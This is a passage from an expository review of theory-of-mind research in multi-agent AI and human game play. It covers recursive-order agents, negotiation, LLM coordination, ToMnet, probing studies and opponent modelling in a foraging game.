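The researchers tested whether order 3 gained little because rock-paper-scissors has only three options, and so at most three different predictions to make. In a five-option version, where each option still loses to exactly one other, order 3 still gained little. The pattern also held in Limited Bidding, where each player has tokens worth 1 to 5, both play one token a round, and the higher token wins. Players can use each token only once, so they have to plan ahead. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014), by the same team,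 also found diminishing returns above order 2 in a trading simulation.

De Weerd and colleagues trace the small gain to how the order-2 opponent adapts. It and the order-3 agent both start out playing like order-0 agents, so their order-1 predictions are accurate and both begin to play like order-1 agents. Order-2 predictions then become accurate, and both move up again. The order-2 opponent cannot model another order-2 agent, so it loses confidence in all its predictions and falls back to order-0 play. When the order-3 agent moves to a lower order to exploit this, the opponent can model it again and returns to higher-order play, so the order-3 agent has to keep adapting to a changing strategy.

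Theory of mind also helped less when opponents were harder to predict. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, each of five options loses to two others. An agent that expects paper can reply with scissors or lizard, so an opponent that knows what the agent expects still cannot be sure of its move. Higher-order agents generally had a smaller advantage in this game, and a slow-learning order-2 agent could lose to an order-1 opponent.

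All these gains depend on opponents always playing whichever option looks best, and would disappear against random play, as in matching pennies. In additional simulations of rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to benefit more from remembering their opponent's past behaviour than from modelling its beliefs, but in Limited Bidding theory of mind helped in ways that memory did not.

### Negotiation in Colored Trails

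*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) studies Colored Trails, a game in which players can gain together. Three players start at the centre of a 5 by 5 board of coloured tiles, each with a goal tile and four coloured chips. To step onto a neighbouring tile, a player hands in a chip of that tile's colour. Reaching the goal earns 50 points. A player who falls short loses 10 points for each missing tile, and every spare chip is worth 5 points. A player stuck three tiles from the goal with three spare chips scores −30 + 15 = −15.

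Before anyone moves, the players have one chance to trade. Two of them, the proposers, simultaneously offer to swap chips with the third, the responder. She accepts the offer that raises her score more, or neither if she would not gain. Everyone can see the board, the goals and all the chips.

One of the paper's worked examples shows what each order adds. An order-0 proposer values an offer by multiplying its own gain by the chance that the responder will accept, which it estimates from past games. It finds two offers that would each gain it 70 points and have an estimated 12.3% chance of acceptance, so it values both at 8.61 and picks one at random. But one offer would leave the responder 10 points worse off, so she would refuse it, while the other would gain her 55.

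An order-1 rival can work this out. It could make an offer that gains the responder 55 and itself 75, but there is a 50% chance that the order-0 proposer also offers her 55, in which case she chooses between them at random. The rival would then win 75% of the time and gain an average of 56.25 points. It instead offers her 60, because that offer is certain to win and gains the rival 70.

An order-2 agent acting as first proposer expects the rival to offer 60. If it matches this, it gains 65 points half the time, for an average of 32.5. To outbid the rival, it would have to give up a chip that it needs to reach its own goal, and would gain only 5, so it matches the offer.

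### Theory of mind helps most in unfamiliar situations

De Weerd and colleagues compared three environments that differed in how much one game resembled the next. In each run, the agents played 1,000 practice games and then one scored game. The scores below are a proposer's average gain from negotiation over 5,000 runs.

| Environment | What changes each game | Practice games in the same situation | Order 0 against order 0 | Order 1 against order 0 |
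| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static board, static goals | Nothing | 1,000 | About 15 | 16.8 |
| Static board, dynamic goals | Goals | About 83 | A small gain | A much larger gain |
| Dynamic board, dynamic goals | Board, chips and goals | Practically none | 0 | 22.0 |

Order 1 gains only about 2 points over order 0 when nothing changes, but 22 points when everything changes. In the first case, an order-0 agent that has seen the same offer succeed or fail hundreds of times hardly needs to know why. In the second, there are 5²⁵ possible boards, about 3 × 10¹⁷, so an order-0 agent almost never sees the same one twice. It starts out certain that the responder will accept anything, so on each new board it asks for all her chips and offers none in return, and she refuses. An order-1 agent can use her goal to work out what she will accept.

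The size of this advantage depends on how limited the order-0 agent is. It keeps a separate record for every board and learns no general rules, such as that responders refuse offers that leave them worse off. A neural network trained on many boards might learn that rule without an explicit model of anyone's goals, but the study did not test one. The order-1 agent also benefits from knowing in advance how the responder decides. The result is good evidence that a correct model of another player's goal carries over to new situations, as in the example of Bob and the ice-cream van, but weaker evidence that theory of mind would beat other ways of generalising.

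Orders above the first added less. In the fully static environment, order 2 outscored order 1, and order 3 outscored order 2, but only against a rival that also used theory of mind. Order 4 brought no gain over order 3. In the other two environments, orders up to the third also helped, though going from order 0 to order 1 helped most.

Much of the benefit of deeper reasoning went to the responder. In the static environment, two order-0 proposers gained about 15 points each and the responder gained 21.4. With two order-2 proposers, the responder gained 28.1, but the proposers gained only 14.4 each. A proposer gains from reasoning more deeply if its rival does not. When both do, they bid against each other and end up no better off, while the responder gets better offers. Order-3 reasoning helped only the proposer using it.

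The researchers suggest that predictability also explains why higher orders usually help less in cooperative games. Competitors try to be hard to predict, which makes simple counting less useful, whereas partners try to be easy to predict. Partners can still fail to coordinate if each expects the other to adjust.

### Mismatched orders in coordination

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied this problem with agents built on Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. Each agent had a fixed order of 0, 1 or 2. An order-0 agent chooses from a description of the situation and treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-*k* agent first predicts what an order-(*k* − 1) partner would do, then picks the action that fits best:

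*πᵢ*⁽ᵏ⁾(*s*) = arg max*ₐ* *Q*(*s*, *πⱼ*⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(*s*), *a*).

Here *s* is the situation, *πⱼ*⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(*s*) is the partner's predicted action, and *Q* is the team's expected total reward. Unlike de Weerd's agents, these agents never revise their view of the partner's order.

In the simplest task, two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds. Each receives 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so each can earn at most 75 points. In one version they see only their partner's last choice, and in the other they see how often their partner has chosen each option. In two other tasks, the agents must cross a small grid to reach their own goals without blocking each other. In the final task, they cook and deliver a soup in Overcooked.

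The table gives averages over 30 runs of each pairing. For pairs of different orders, it averages the results from both seatings. More points and fewer steps are better. Failed runs count as the maximum number of steps.

| Orders of the pair | A/B game, last choice only (points of 75) | A/B game, counts (points of 75) | Wider grid (steps, limit 30) | Narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | Overcooked (steps, limit 100) |
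| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 50 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 97 |

Pairs one order apart did well in every task, and all other pairs did badly. In Overcooked, pairs one order apart took about 44 to 51 steps, depending on which agent took which position, while the other pairs took about 84 to 100. A higher order alone did not help, since two order-2 agents did far worse than an order-0 agent with an order-1 partner.

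### Why only odd and even orders matter in the A/B game

In the version where agents see only the last choice, the scores of 0 and 75 follow from the definition. Let *xᵢ* be agent *i*'s last choice and *xⱼ* its partner's.

1. An order-0 agent acts as if its partner will repeat *xⱼ*, so it chooses the opposite of *xⱼ*.
2. An order-1 agent expects an order-0 partner to choose the opposite of *xᵢ*. To differ from that, it repeats *xᵢ*.
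3. An order-2 agent expects an order-1 partner to repeat *xⱼ*, so it chooses the opposite of *xⱼ*, exactly as an order-0 agent would.

Each further order reverses the choice, so even-order agents always choose the opposite of their partner's last choice and odd-order agents repeat their own.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. An even-order agent switches to B and an odd-order agent stays with A. If one agent is even and the other odd, their choices now differ and they score. If both are even or both are odd, their choices match again, so they fail and the same thing happens in the next round. Once their choices differ, the opposite of the partner's last choice is the agent's own last choice, so agents of every order repeat their choices and the pair succeeds in every later round.

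Mu and colleagues started every run with both agents having made the same choice. If the starting choices had been random, about half the mismatched pairs would have chosen differently by luck and scored in every round.

By the same argument, agents in this game would coordinate perfectly whenever their orders differ by an odd number, such as 0 and 3. An agent can also predict its partner perfectly even if its model of that partner is wrong. When an order-1 agent is paired with an order-2 agent, it wrongly models its partner as order 0, but its predictions are right because orders 0 and 2 act alike.

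A more capable language model would not fix the mismatch, because the agents fail by following the definition correctly. Two agents flipping coins would average 37.5 points, so two order-1 agents do worse by anticipating each other than they would by choosing at random.

When the agents see counts instead, some mismatched pairs do eventually make different choices. Two even-order agents keep switching together until the counts of A and B are nearly equal, and then random variation in the language model's output can separate them. Two order-1 agents never switch, so their counts never even out and they score 0.

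### An agent that estimates its partner's order

Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent tries to work out which order its partner is using. It keeps three hypothetical partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and asks each what it would do next. It then acts on one of these predictions, observes the partner's real action and records which hypotheses were wrong. The researchers tried two standard rules for choosing between the predictions:

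- **Follow-the-Leader** uses the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes so far.
- **Hedge** gives each hypothesis a weight, multiplies the weight by about 0.37 after each mistake, and picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to the weights.

In the A/B game, the Follow-the-Leader agent scored the full 75 points with a fixed partner of order 0 or 2, and 70 with an order-1 partner. The 5-point gap would be expected if the agent starts by assuming its partner is order 0. It would then predict order-0 and order-2 partners correctly but lose one round with an order-1 partner. Hedge scored between 70 and 73 with the same partners. In Overcooked, both versions finished in about 44 to 58 steps, close to the matched pairs.

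Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 together. Each begins by expecting the other to switch, so both stay. Each then concludes that the other is of order 1 and will stay again, so both switch. Each of the three hypotheses has now been wrong once, and the cycle restarts. Each agent is wrong in every round, although any one of its hypotheses would have been right half the time. Hedge's random choices break this symmetry. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points when they saw only the last choice and 64 when they saw counts.

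A rule with no theory of mind does about as well in this game. Suppose an agent keeps its choice after a success and flips a coin after a failure. With a fixed-order partner or a copy of itself, it has an even chance of success in each round until it first succeeds, and then it succeeds every time. On average it loses one round and scores 70. The A/B game therefore shows that a wrong assumption about a partner's order can lower an agent's score, but not that estimating the order is the best way to avoid this.

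The Overcooked results are harder to match with such a simple rule, but there too another method did about as well as the adaptive agents. When Mu and colleagues paired different types of agent with one another, the adaptive agents averaged 48 steps with Follow-the-Leader and 49 with Hedge. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, with no explicit theory of mind, also averaged 49, while agents with fixed orders of theory of mind took 56 to 65.

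The adaptive agents mostly classified that trained agent as order 0, and the researchers concluded that it showed no genuine theory of mind. This inference is shaky because order-0 and order-2 agents often choose the same action. Hedge's weights, 0.55 for order 0 and 0.36 for order 2, do not clearly separate the two.

Matching orders matters less when several actions would work. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the A/B game, so that two of the three options succeed whatever the partner chooses. They also raised the language model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes its output more random. With only the last choice visible, mismatched pairs now scored between 41 and 66 points and matched pairs between 47 and 74. Pairs of orders 0 and 2 even beat pairs of orders 1 and 2. Because they changed both the game and the temperature at once, it is unclear how much each change contributed.

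### How deeply people reason

Economists have estimated how many steps of this kind people take. A common test is the beauty contest game, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but group averages in experiments typically fall between 20 and 35.

Level-k models explain this by assuming that people stop after a few steps. A step-0 player picks at random and averages 50. A step-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33, and a step-2 player expects 33 and picks 22. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that these models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does.

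The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changes one assumption. Each player expects a mixture of all the lower steps, in their true proportions, instead of only the step just below. The share of players who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution,

*f*(*k*) = e^(−*τ*) *τ*ᵏ / *k*!,

where *τ* is the average number of steps. With *τ* = 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 20% take more. A step-2 player then expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. That implies an average of 40, so the player picks 27 instead of 22.

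Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits data from many games, though estimates vary widely between groups. In the beauty contest, they were 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 3.0 for a group of Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. In one version of the game, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate. De Weerd and colleagues cite a lower estimate by Wright and Leyton-Brown, closer to 0.5 steps.

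These steps do not exactly match orders of theory of mind. A step-1 player responds to random play and attributes no reasoning to others, so it is closer to an order-0 agent. De Weerd and colleagues equate second-order theory of mind with more than two steps. By that count, people who average 1.5 steps are between orders 0 and 1.

Turn-taking games also suggest that people rarely follow nested arguments to the end. Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?*, had 50 people play against a computer. In one game, the participant could stop at once and take 2 points, or pass. After a pass, the computer could stop, which gave the participant 1 point and the computer 3, or pass back, which let the participant take 4 and leave the computer with 1. A participant who expects the computer to foresee this should therefore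 stop at once.

Only 13 of the 50 participants stopped in more than half of their eight rounds of this game. Passing could be reasonable, because the computer sometimes acted on a wrong guess about the participant's plan. A participant who thought the computer was equally likely to stop or pass would expect 2.5 points from passing. When Ghosh and colleagues asked participants to explain their strategies, most mentioned their own attitude to risk and the attitude they attributed to the computer.

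In another experiment, shallow reasoning led people to risk large penalties. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), 802 people played a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time. They do best by meeting in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to their office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, the penalty can be hundreds of times larger than the penalty for meeting.

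Someone who arrives at 8:50 should choose the office, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should then choose the office too, because the colleague may arrive at 8:50, and the same reasoning applies back to the earliest arrival time. With any earlier cut-off for going to the canteen, the two colleagues can still arrive on opposite sides of it and go to different places. Participants still kept trying to meet, even when they were only one or two steps of this reasoning away from 9:00.

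Differences in reasoning depth can help a group coordinate, much as they help pairs in the A/B game. Camerer and colleagues studied a game in which players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. If all players assumed that everyone else reasoned exactly one step less than they did, odd-step players would enter only large markets and even-step players only small ones. If players instead expect others to reason at a mixture of depths, those who reason further enter when they expect the others to leave room. The model then predicts that entry will broadly rise with market size, as it does in experiments.

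Camerer and colleagues also estimated how much more people could earn by thinking further. They calculated the payoff from best-responding to the cognitive hierarchy model's forecasts, which is roughly what a player who reasons many steps would do. This would have raised participants' earnings by about 7% to 9% in four of five sets of experiments and by 40% in the fifth, which used games whose equilibrium requires players to randomise. Best-responding to the Nash equilibrium forecast would have gained less in every set, and in the fifth it would have lowered earnings by about 5%.

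## Machine Theory of Mind: a network trained to predict other agents

De Weerd and colleagues hand-coded their agents' assumptions about how other players reason. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict other agents' behavior using recordings of them. ToMnet is the usual starting point for work on learned agent models.

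### Three networks trained together

ToMnet observes one agent at a time. It receives recordings of that agent in a few small gridworlds and predicts what it will do in another. It never receives the agent's identity, rewards or policy. It has three parts:

| Part | Takes in | Puts out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character network | The agent's past episodes | A vector describing the agent's lasting traits |
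| Mental-state network | The current episode so far, and the character vector | A vector describing the agent's present state of mind |
| Prediction network | Both vectors and the current state of the grid | Probabilities for the next action, for which objects the agent will consume and for which squares it will occupy |

If Bob's earlier walks all ended at an ice-cream van, the character vector could encode that he likes ice cream. The mental-state vector could encode that he passed the van today before it moved.

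The character network turns each past episode *τⱼ* into a vector *f*(*τⱼ*) and sums these vectors. Training adjusts all three parts at once to reduce the prediction error. The error for next-action prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability ToMnet assigned to the action the agent took.

This is meta-learning, or learning to learn, because the training examples come from many different agents. Memorising one agent isn't enough, so ToMnet has to learn to predict a new agent's behaviour from a few episodes. When it is applied to a new agent after training, its weights stay fixed and only the two vectors change. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a Bayesian prior about agents in general, and the vector for one agent to a posterior.

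### From random agents to trained ones

The first agents moved on an 11 by 11 grid and ignored their surroundings. Each chose among five actions (four directions and staying put) with fixed probabilities. A parameter *α* controlled how uneven those probabilities were. An agent nearly always repeated one action at *α* = 0.01 and mixed the actions at *α* = 3.

If an agent has taken the same action in all *n* observations, an ideal Bayesian observer expects that action again with probability (*n* + *α*)/(*n* + 5*α*). One observation raises the probability from 20% to 96% when *α* = 0.01, but only to 25% when *α* = 3. ToMnets trained on 1,000 agents of one kind came close to these ideal predictions. A ToMnet trained on both kinds also learned to infer which kind it was watching.

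The next experiment used agents with goals. Each grid held four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one of them and planned the best route to it. ToMnet learned to predict an agent's route and final object in a new grid after watching a single past episode. When it saw only one moment from each of several past episodes, its predictions were about as good as those of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method that assumes agents pursue rewards.

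Rabinowitz and colleagues also heavily penalized movement for 20% of the agents, which therefore usually took the nearest object. If an agent had gone out of its way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again, but if the agent had taken a green object that was closest, ToMnet predicted that it would take whatever was nearby next time.

ToMnet's character vectors grouped agents by preferred object even when the network was trained only to predict the next action, with no labels for the agents' goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) similarly reports that linear probes could decode the current subgoal from the internal activity of a transformer trained on unlabelled gridworld behaviour.

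The third group were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to reach a subgoal and then a preferred object. Some had memory but no sight, some saw a 5 by 5 window but had no memory, and some had both. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and was tested on 120 others. The table shows ToMnet's error on the new agents, with and without each of its parts.

| Version of ToMnet | Error on next action | Error on objects consumed |
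| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction network only | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| With mental-state network | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| With character network | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| All three parts | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| All three, with vectors shuffled between agents | 2.02 | 0.77 |

An error of 1.12 corresponds to giving the true action a typical probability of 33%, and 0.73 corresponds to 48%. Guessing evenly among the five actions would give an error of 1.61. ToMnet did worse than even guessing when it was given another agent's vectors, so its predictions depended on what it had inferred about the individual agent. The character network contributed most to predicting which objects an agent would consume, while both vectors helped to predict its next action.

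ToMnet also picked up a difference that its designers had not noticed. When they limited how much information the character vector could hold, the vectors for agents with sight but no memory formed two clusters. Agents in one cluster explored by following walls on the left, and agents in the other followed walls on the right.

### A false-belief test in a gridworld

Rabinowitz and colleagues added a rule to these mazes to create false beliefs. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, the other four objects had a 10% chance of instantly trading places. An agent with a 5 by 5 window sees only two squares in each direction. If its preferred object moves outside that window, the agent still heads for where it last saw the object.

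"Machine Theory of Mind" used this to build a version of the Sally-Anne test. The agent passed its preferred object, walked to the subgoal and then had to go back to the object. If the agent saw the object swapped to a new position, it was much less likely to turn back, while a swap out of its sight made no difference. Although ToMnet received the whole grid, including the object's new position, it correctly predicted both patterns.

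A broader test on randomly generated mazes compared each swap's actual effect on the agent's next-action probabilities with the effect ToMnet predicted. ToMnet correctly predicted that nearby swaps would matter more, but it overestimated the effect of distant swaps because it did not learn a sharp limit to the agent's sight. When trained on agents with different fields of view, it learned to estimate each agent's range of sight from its past behaviour.

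Most surprisingly, a ToMnet trained on recordings without any swaps made predictions that followed the same pattern, although those recordings never showed an agent acting on a false belief of this kind.

Another version of ToMnet predicted the agents' beliefs directly, as a probability for each square where an object might be. The researchers trained the agents to report their beliefs and used these reports as ToMnet's training labels. They acknowledge that real observers rarely have such access to others' beliefs.

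### Prediction without a stake

ToMnet takes no actions and earns no reward, so these experiments measure how well it predicts behavior but don't test whether prediction would help an agent. Each observed agent was alone in its grid, with no co-players to respond to, and ToMnet's predictions could not change what it did. ToMnet also received a full view of the grid, whereas an acting agent would usually have only a partial one.

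Another obstacle is the large amount of training data ToMnet needs, which *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists as a limitation. Apart from the random-agent experiment, each ToMnet trained on 32 million examples (2 million batches of 16). An agent that must learn about others while learning to act may not get that many.

Rabinowitz and colleagues wrote that an important next step was to put ToMnet inside an agent that acts. In later foraging experiments, an agent's policy received predicted goals as input.

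### Do ordinary agents infer intentions?

An agent trained only for reward might still learn to predict other agents if doing so helps it earn more. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) looked for signs of this, and an extended journal version (2022) repeated the analysis.

The three agents learned with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm in which each agent learns from all agents' observations and actions during training but afterwards acts only on its own observation. They had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and none was assigned a particular landmark. Each agent observed its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network had two hidden layers and no memory.

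After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes and trained linear probes to predict, from one agent's hidden layers, which landmark another agent would cover at the end. Chance accuracy was 33%. Probes on the first hidden layer scored 50% to 70% in the preprint and 55% to 80% in the journal version, and their accuracy rose during the episode. Control probes on the raw observations stayed close to chance, so the network had made this information easier for a linear probe to read. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of control when probing a puzzle-solving agent for its own plans.

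"Intention" may overstate what the probes found. The network had no memory, so it could work only from positions at a single moment. The journal version suggests that the probes could beat chance even in the first step if agents tend to go to the closest landmark, and notes that a linear probe cannot compute distances from raw coordinates. A hidden layer that just encoded which agents were close to which landmarks would therefore explain much of the gap between the two sets of probes.

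### Why the agents failed with new partners

The landmark agents also coordinated without much need to infer each other's intentions. In one training run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes, while agents 1 and 2 each covered their most frequent landmark about three-quarters of the time. A probe could have scored well by always guessing the same landmark, so the researchers ran their main probes on agents trained with a variant that weakened these habits.

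To test how well the agents adapted, the researchers paired each one with two "Sheldon" agents, named after a television character who always sits in the same spot. Each Sheldon agent went straight to a fixed landmark, leaving one free. An agent that could infer its partners' intentions should have found the task easy. Agent 3 completed the team's task in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 2% when landmark 2 was free.

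The researchers then tried three changes to training. The table shows how often the team covered all three landmarks, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | With training partners | With Sheldon agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard MADDPG | 55% | 31% |
| Several versions of each agent | 61% | 30% |
| One network shared by all agents | 33% | 38% |
| Shuffled agent order | 43% | 40% |

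Under standard training, the same partner always appears in the same place in an agent's observation, so the agent can learn that the partner listed first goes to landmark 1 and ignore where that partner is heading. Shuffling the order in each episode removed that cue and narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners, but partly because agents did worse with familiar ones. Training several versions of each agent did not help with Sheldon agents, because the versions still developed favourite landmarks.

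### The shortcut objection

In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that results like these are weak evidence of theory of mind. Training rewards a network for solving a task by any means, and no known task requires attributing mental states. A network may therefore learn a shortcut, a simpler rule that happens to work in the training environment.

Aru and colleagues' main example is an experiment, modelled on studies of chimpanzees, in which a subordinate agent learned to take food only when a dominant agent could not see it. A rule based on the dominant agent's position and orientation relative to the food would produce the same behaviour as taking its perspective. They suggest that ToMnet might likewise have used positions and distances, and that the landmark agents might have relied on every agent's starting position, but they do not claim that the networks did so.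 Three of the paper's four authors had worked on the landmark study.

The Sally-Anne test is more informative for children than for a network trained on thousands of similar episodes, because children develop theory of mind without practising the test and the network may have learned only the test. For the same reason, a score means little without a baseline. *ToM2Vec* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to coordinate, reports a score of 0.88 on a Sally-Anne-style test, but the agent scored 0.74 before the training.

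ToMnet's predictions are partial evidence that it represents agents' beliefs. It predicted the effects of swaps the agent had not seen, without training on any, and it adjusted its predictions to how far each agent could see, which a single fixed distance rule could not do. But in these grids an agent sees whatever falls within a fixed window around it, so whether it sees a change depends only on distance. A ToMnet that learned that an agent ignores changes more than two squares away would predict the agent's behavior correctly without representing its beliefs. Grids where walls block the view would distinguish the two explanations, because an object could then move near the agent without being seen.

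A broader reply is that shortcuts may be part of theory of mind. Aru and colleagues concede that adults also fall back on simple cues, especially when they are busy with something else. Rabinowitz and colleagues judge a model of another agent by how useful it is for prediction and planning, not by whether it mirrors the agent's inner workings. On that view, a distance rule is a poor model only where it gives wrong predictions. Both sides can therefore agree that the next experiment should test the network where the shortcut and the agent's belief predict different actions.

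Aru and colleagues also recommend using probes to find the part of the network that seems to represent another agent's mental state, then removing that part and testing whether the network can still do the task. If it can, the network was probably using a shortcut or did not need that part.

### Probing and editing since 2025

The Overcooked experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues avoids some of these problems because the starting positions do not reveal a partner's speed. Some test partners were faster or slower than any in training, and the agent still tended to give them the job they did best. But speed is an ability, not a belief or an intention, and Mon-Williams and colleagues did not try the removal test.

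Work on language models has gone further in testing whether such information affects behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that internal representations of a story character's beliefs influence a model's answers. However, irrelevant changes to the prompt also alter these representations.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to ToMnet that makes removal and editing easy. Simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as a place to eat or attend class. Each has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed. The model estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then uses those estimates and the current walk so far to predict the destination. Unlike the basic ToMnet, it trains on labels for each pedestrian's actual preferences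 and beliefs.

Halfway through a walk, the model's top guess was right 36% of the time, compared with about 4% for a random guess. It was much worse at finding false beliefs. Its overall accuracy on beliefs was 76%, lower than the 79% or more it would get by always answering "open", since at least 19 of the 24 answers are "open". Its F1 score, which combines the share of false beliefs a model finds with the share of its detections that are right, was 33%, compared with 0% for always answering "open".

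Doering and colleagues then changed the estimates by hand. When they replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for one kind of place, the predicted probability of going to places of that kind rose by an average of 34 percentage points. When they marked the true destination as closed in the pedestrian's estimated beliefs, the model reliably became less likely to predict it. The model therefore used both estimates. But a version trained without the belief estimate predicted destinations almost as well, within one percentage point, while a version without preferences did much worse. The belief estimate may have been too inaccurate to help, or preferences and the path so far may have been enough.

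## When predicting an opponent's goal raises reward: foraging with limited vision

ToMnet only observed other agents. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) gave similar predictions to an agent that competes for food. They compared its reward with that of an agent without the predictions to find out when an opponent model (an agent model of a competitor) raises reward.

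### The foraging game

Two agents move around an 11 by 11 grid and eat any food they reach. A piece of food is worth 1 point, or half a point to each agent if both arrive at once. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agents cannot see through walls, and see only the squares within a radius of 2 (thick fog) or 5 (thin fog). The food and the starting positions are the same in every episode, so an agent is mainly uncertain about where its opponent is heading. An agent that walks towards the nearest piece of food wastes several moves if its opponent is about to take it.

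The dense map has five pieces of food close together in the centre, and the sparse map has seven pieces spread out behind walls. Both maps are symmetric, so two equally good players should each average half the food, which is 2.5 pieces on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one. This half share is the symmetric game value, and an agent can score more than 100% of it by exploiting a weak opponent.

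Petran and Edelkamp scripted three opponents:

- The greedy forager heads for the nearest food, but switches to another piece if it believes the learner is closer.
- The random forager picks a piece of food at random and pursues it until someone has eaten it.
- The tracker sees the whole grid, races to the food nearest the learner that it can reach first, and waits there.

The learning agents trained only against the greedy forager and then faced all three.

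### How the agent predicts a destination

Both learning agents are deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the future reward *Q* of each possible action. The plain agent bases its estimates on its current view. The modelling agent also receives a heatmap, which gives the probability that each square is the opponent's next destination. It produces the heatmap in three steps:

1. A transformer, a network that processes sequences, reads the current view and up to 50 earlier ones. Each view comes with its difference from the one before, which can reveal that some food has disappeared or that the opponent has just left the visible area.
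2. The transformer gives each of the 121 squares a score *g*. The probability of square *i* is exp(*gᵢ*) / Σ exp(*gⱼ*), where the sum runs over all squares.
3. The heatmap joins the Q-network's input as an extra layer, lined up with the layers that show the walls, the food and the agent itself.

Petran and Edelkamp chose a map to describe the opponent's goal because the much larger encoding of the grid could easily outweigh a short vector.

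The opponent never reveals its goal, so the transformer's training labels are assigned in hindsight. For example, if the opponent eats at step 12 and next eats at step 20, the square where it ate at step 20 becomes the label for steps 13 to 20. If the opponent reaches no more food, the label is its final position. Blurring the label around each square penalizes near misses less than distant ones. The labels record where the opponent ended up, which may differ from where it was heading earlier if it switched goals.

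Training both networks together from scratch did not work. The first heatmaps were noise, so the Q-network learned to give them almost no weight and rarely started using them later. Petran and Edelkamp therefore trained the transformer first, on recorded games between the two scripted foragers. The heatmap was then informative from the Q-network's first episode, and both networks continued to learn.

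### Fewer failed runs and higher scores

A Q-network learns by moving each estimate towards a target. In one-step learning the target is

*rₜ* + *γQₜ₊₁*,

where *rₜ* is the reward just received, *Qₜ₊₁* is the network's own estimate for the best next action, and *γ* = 0.985 makes later rewards count slightly less. Three-step learning uses three real rewards before relying on an estimate:

*rₜ* + *γrₜ₊₁* + *γ*²*rₜ₊₂* + *γ*³*Qₜ₊₃*.

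When food is many moves away, one-step learning passes information about it back one move at a time, through estimates that may still be wrong.

Petran and Edelkamp trained each agent with three random seeds per configuration. With one-step learning, some of the plain agent's runs ended with very poor policies (degenerate seeds) in three of the four combinations of map and fog. On the sparse map in thin fog, all three of its runs finished at 37% to 46% of the game value. The modelling agent had no degenerate seeds in any configuration.

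Both agents trained successfully with three-step learning. The table shows how many of the seven pieces of food on the sparse map each agent collected on average. The last column gives the result for the modelling agent with its heatmap blanked after training.

| Opponent | Fog | Plain agent | Modelling agent | Heatmap blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy forager | Thick | 2.69 | 3.33 | 2.23 |
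| Greedy forager | Thin | 3.09 | 3.50 | 3.02 |
| Random forager | Thick | 2.46 | 2.77 | 2.10 |
| Random forager | Thin | 2.29 | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Tracker | Thick | 1.97 | 2.09 | 1.71 |
| Tracker | Thin | 2.27 | 2.29 | 2.17 |

Against the greedy forager, the modelling agent recovered 95% of the game value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog, compared with 77% and 88% for the plain agent. It also did better against the random forager, which neither Q-network had been trained against, although in thick fog its lead of 0.31 was only as large as the variation in that lead between seeds. The first phase of the transformer predictor's training included the random forager, so this result shows that the policy transfers to a new opponent but not that the predictor does.

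### What blanking the heatmap separates

An opponent model could make training steadier, leaving the agent with a better policy even if it no longer uses the heatmap, or it could supply useful predictions during play. To separate these effects, Petran and Edelkamp tested the trained agent with the heatmap set to zero.

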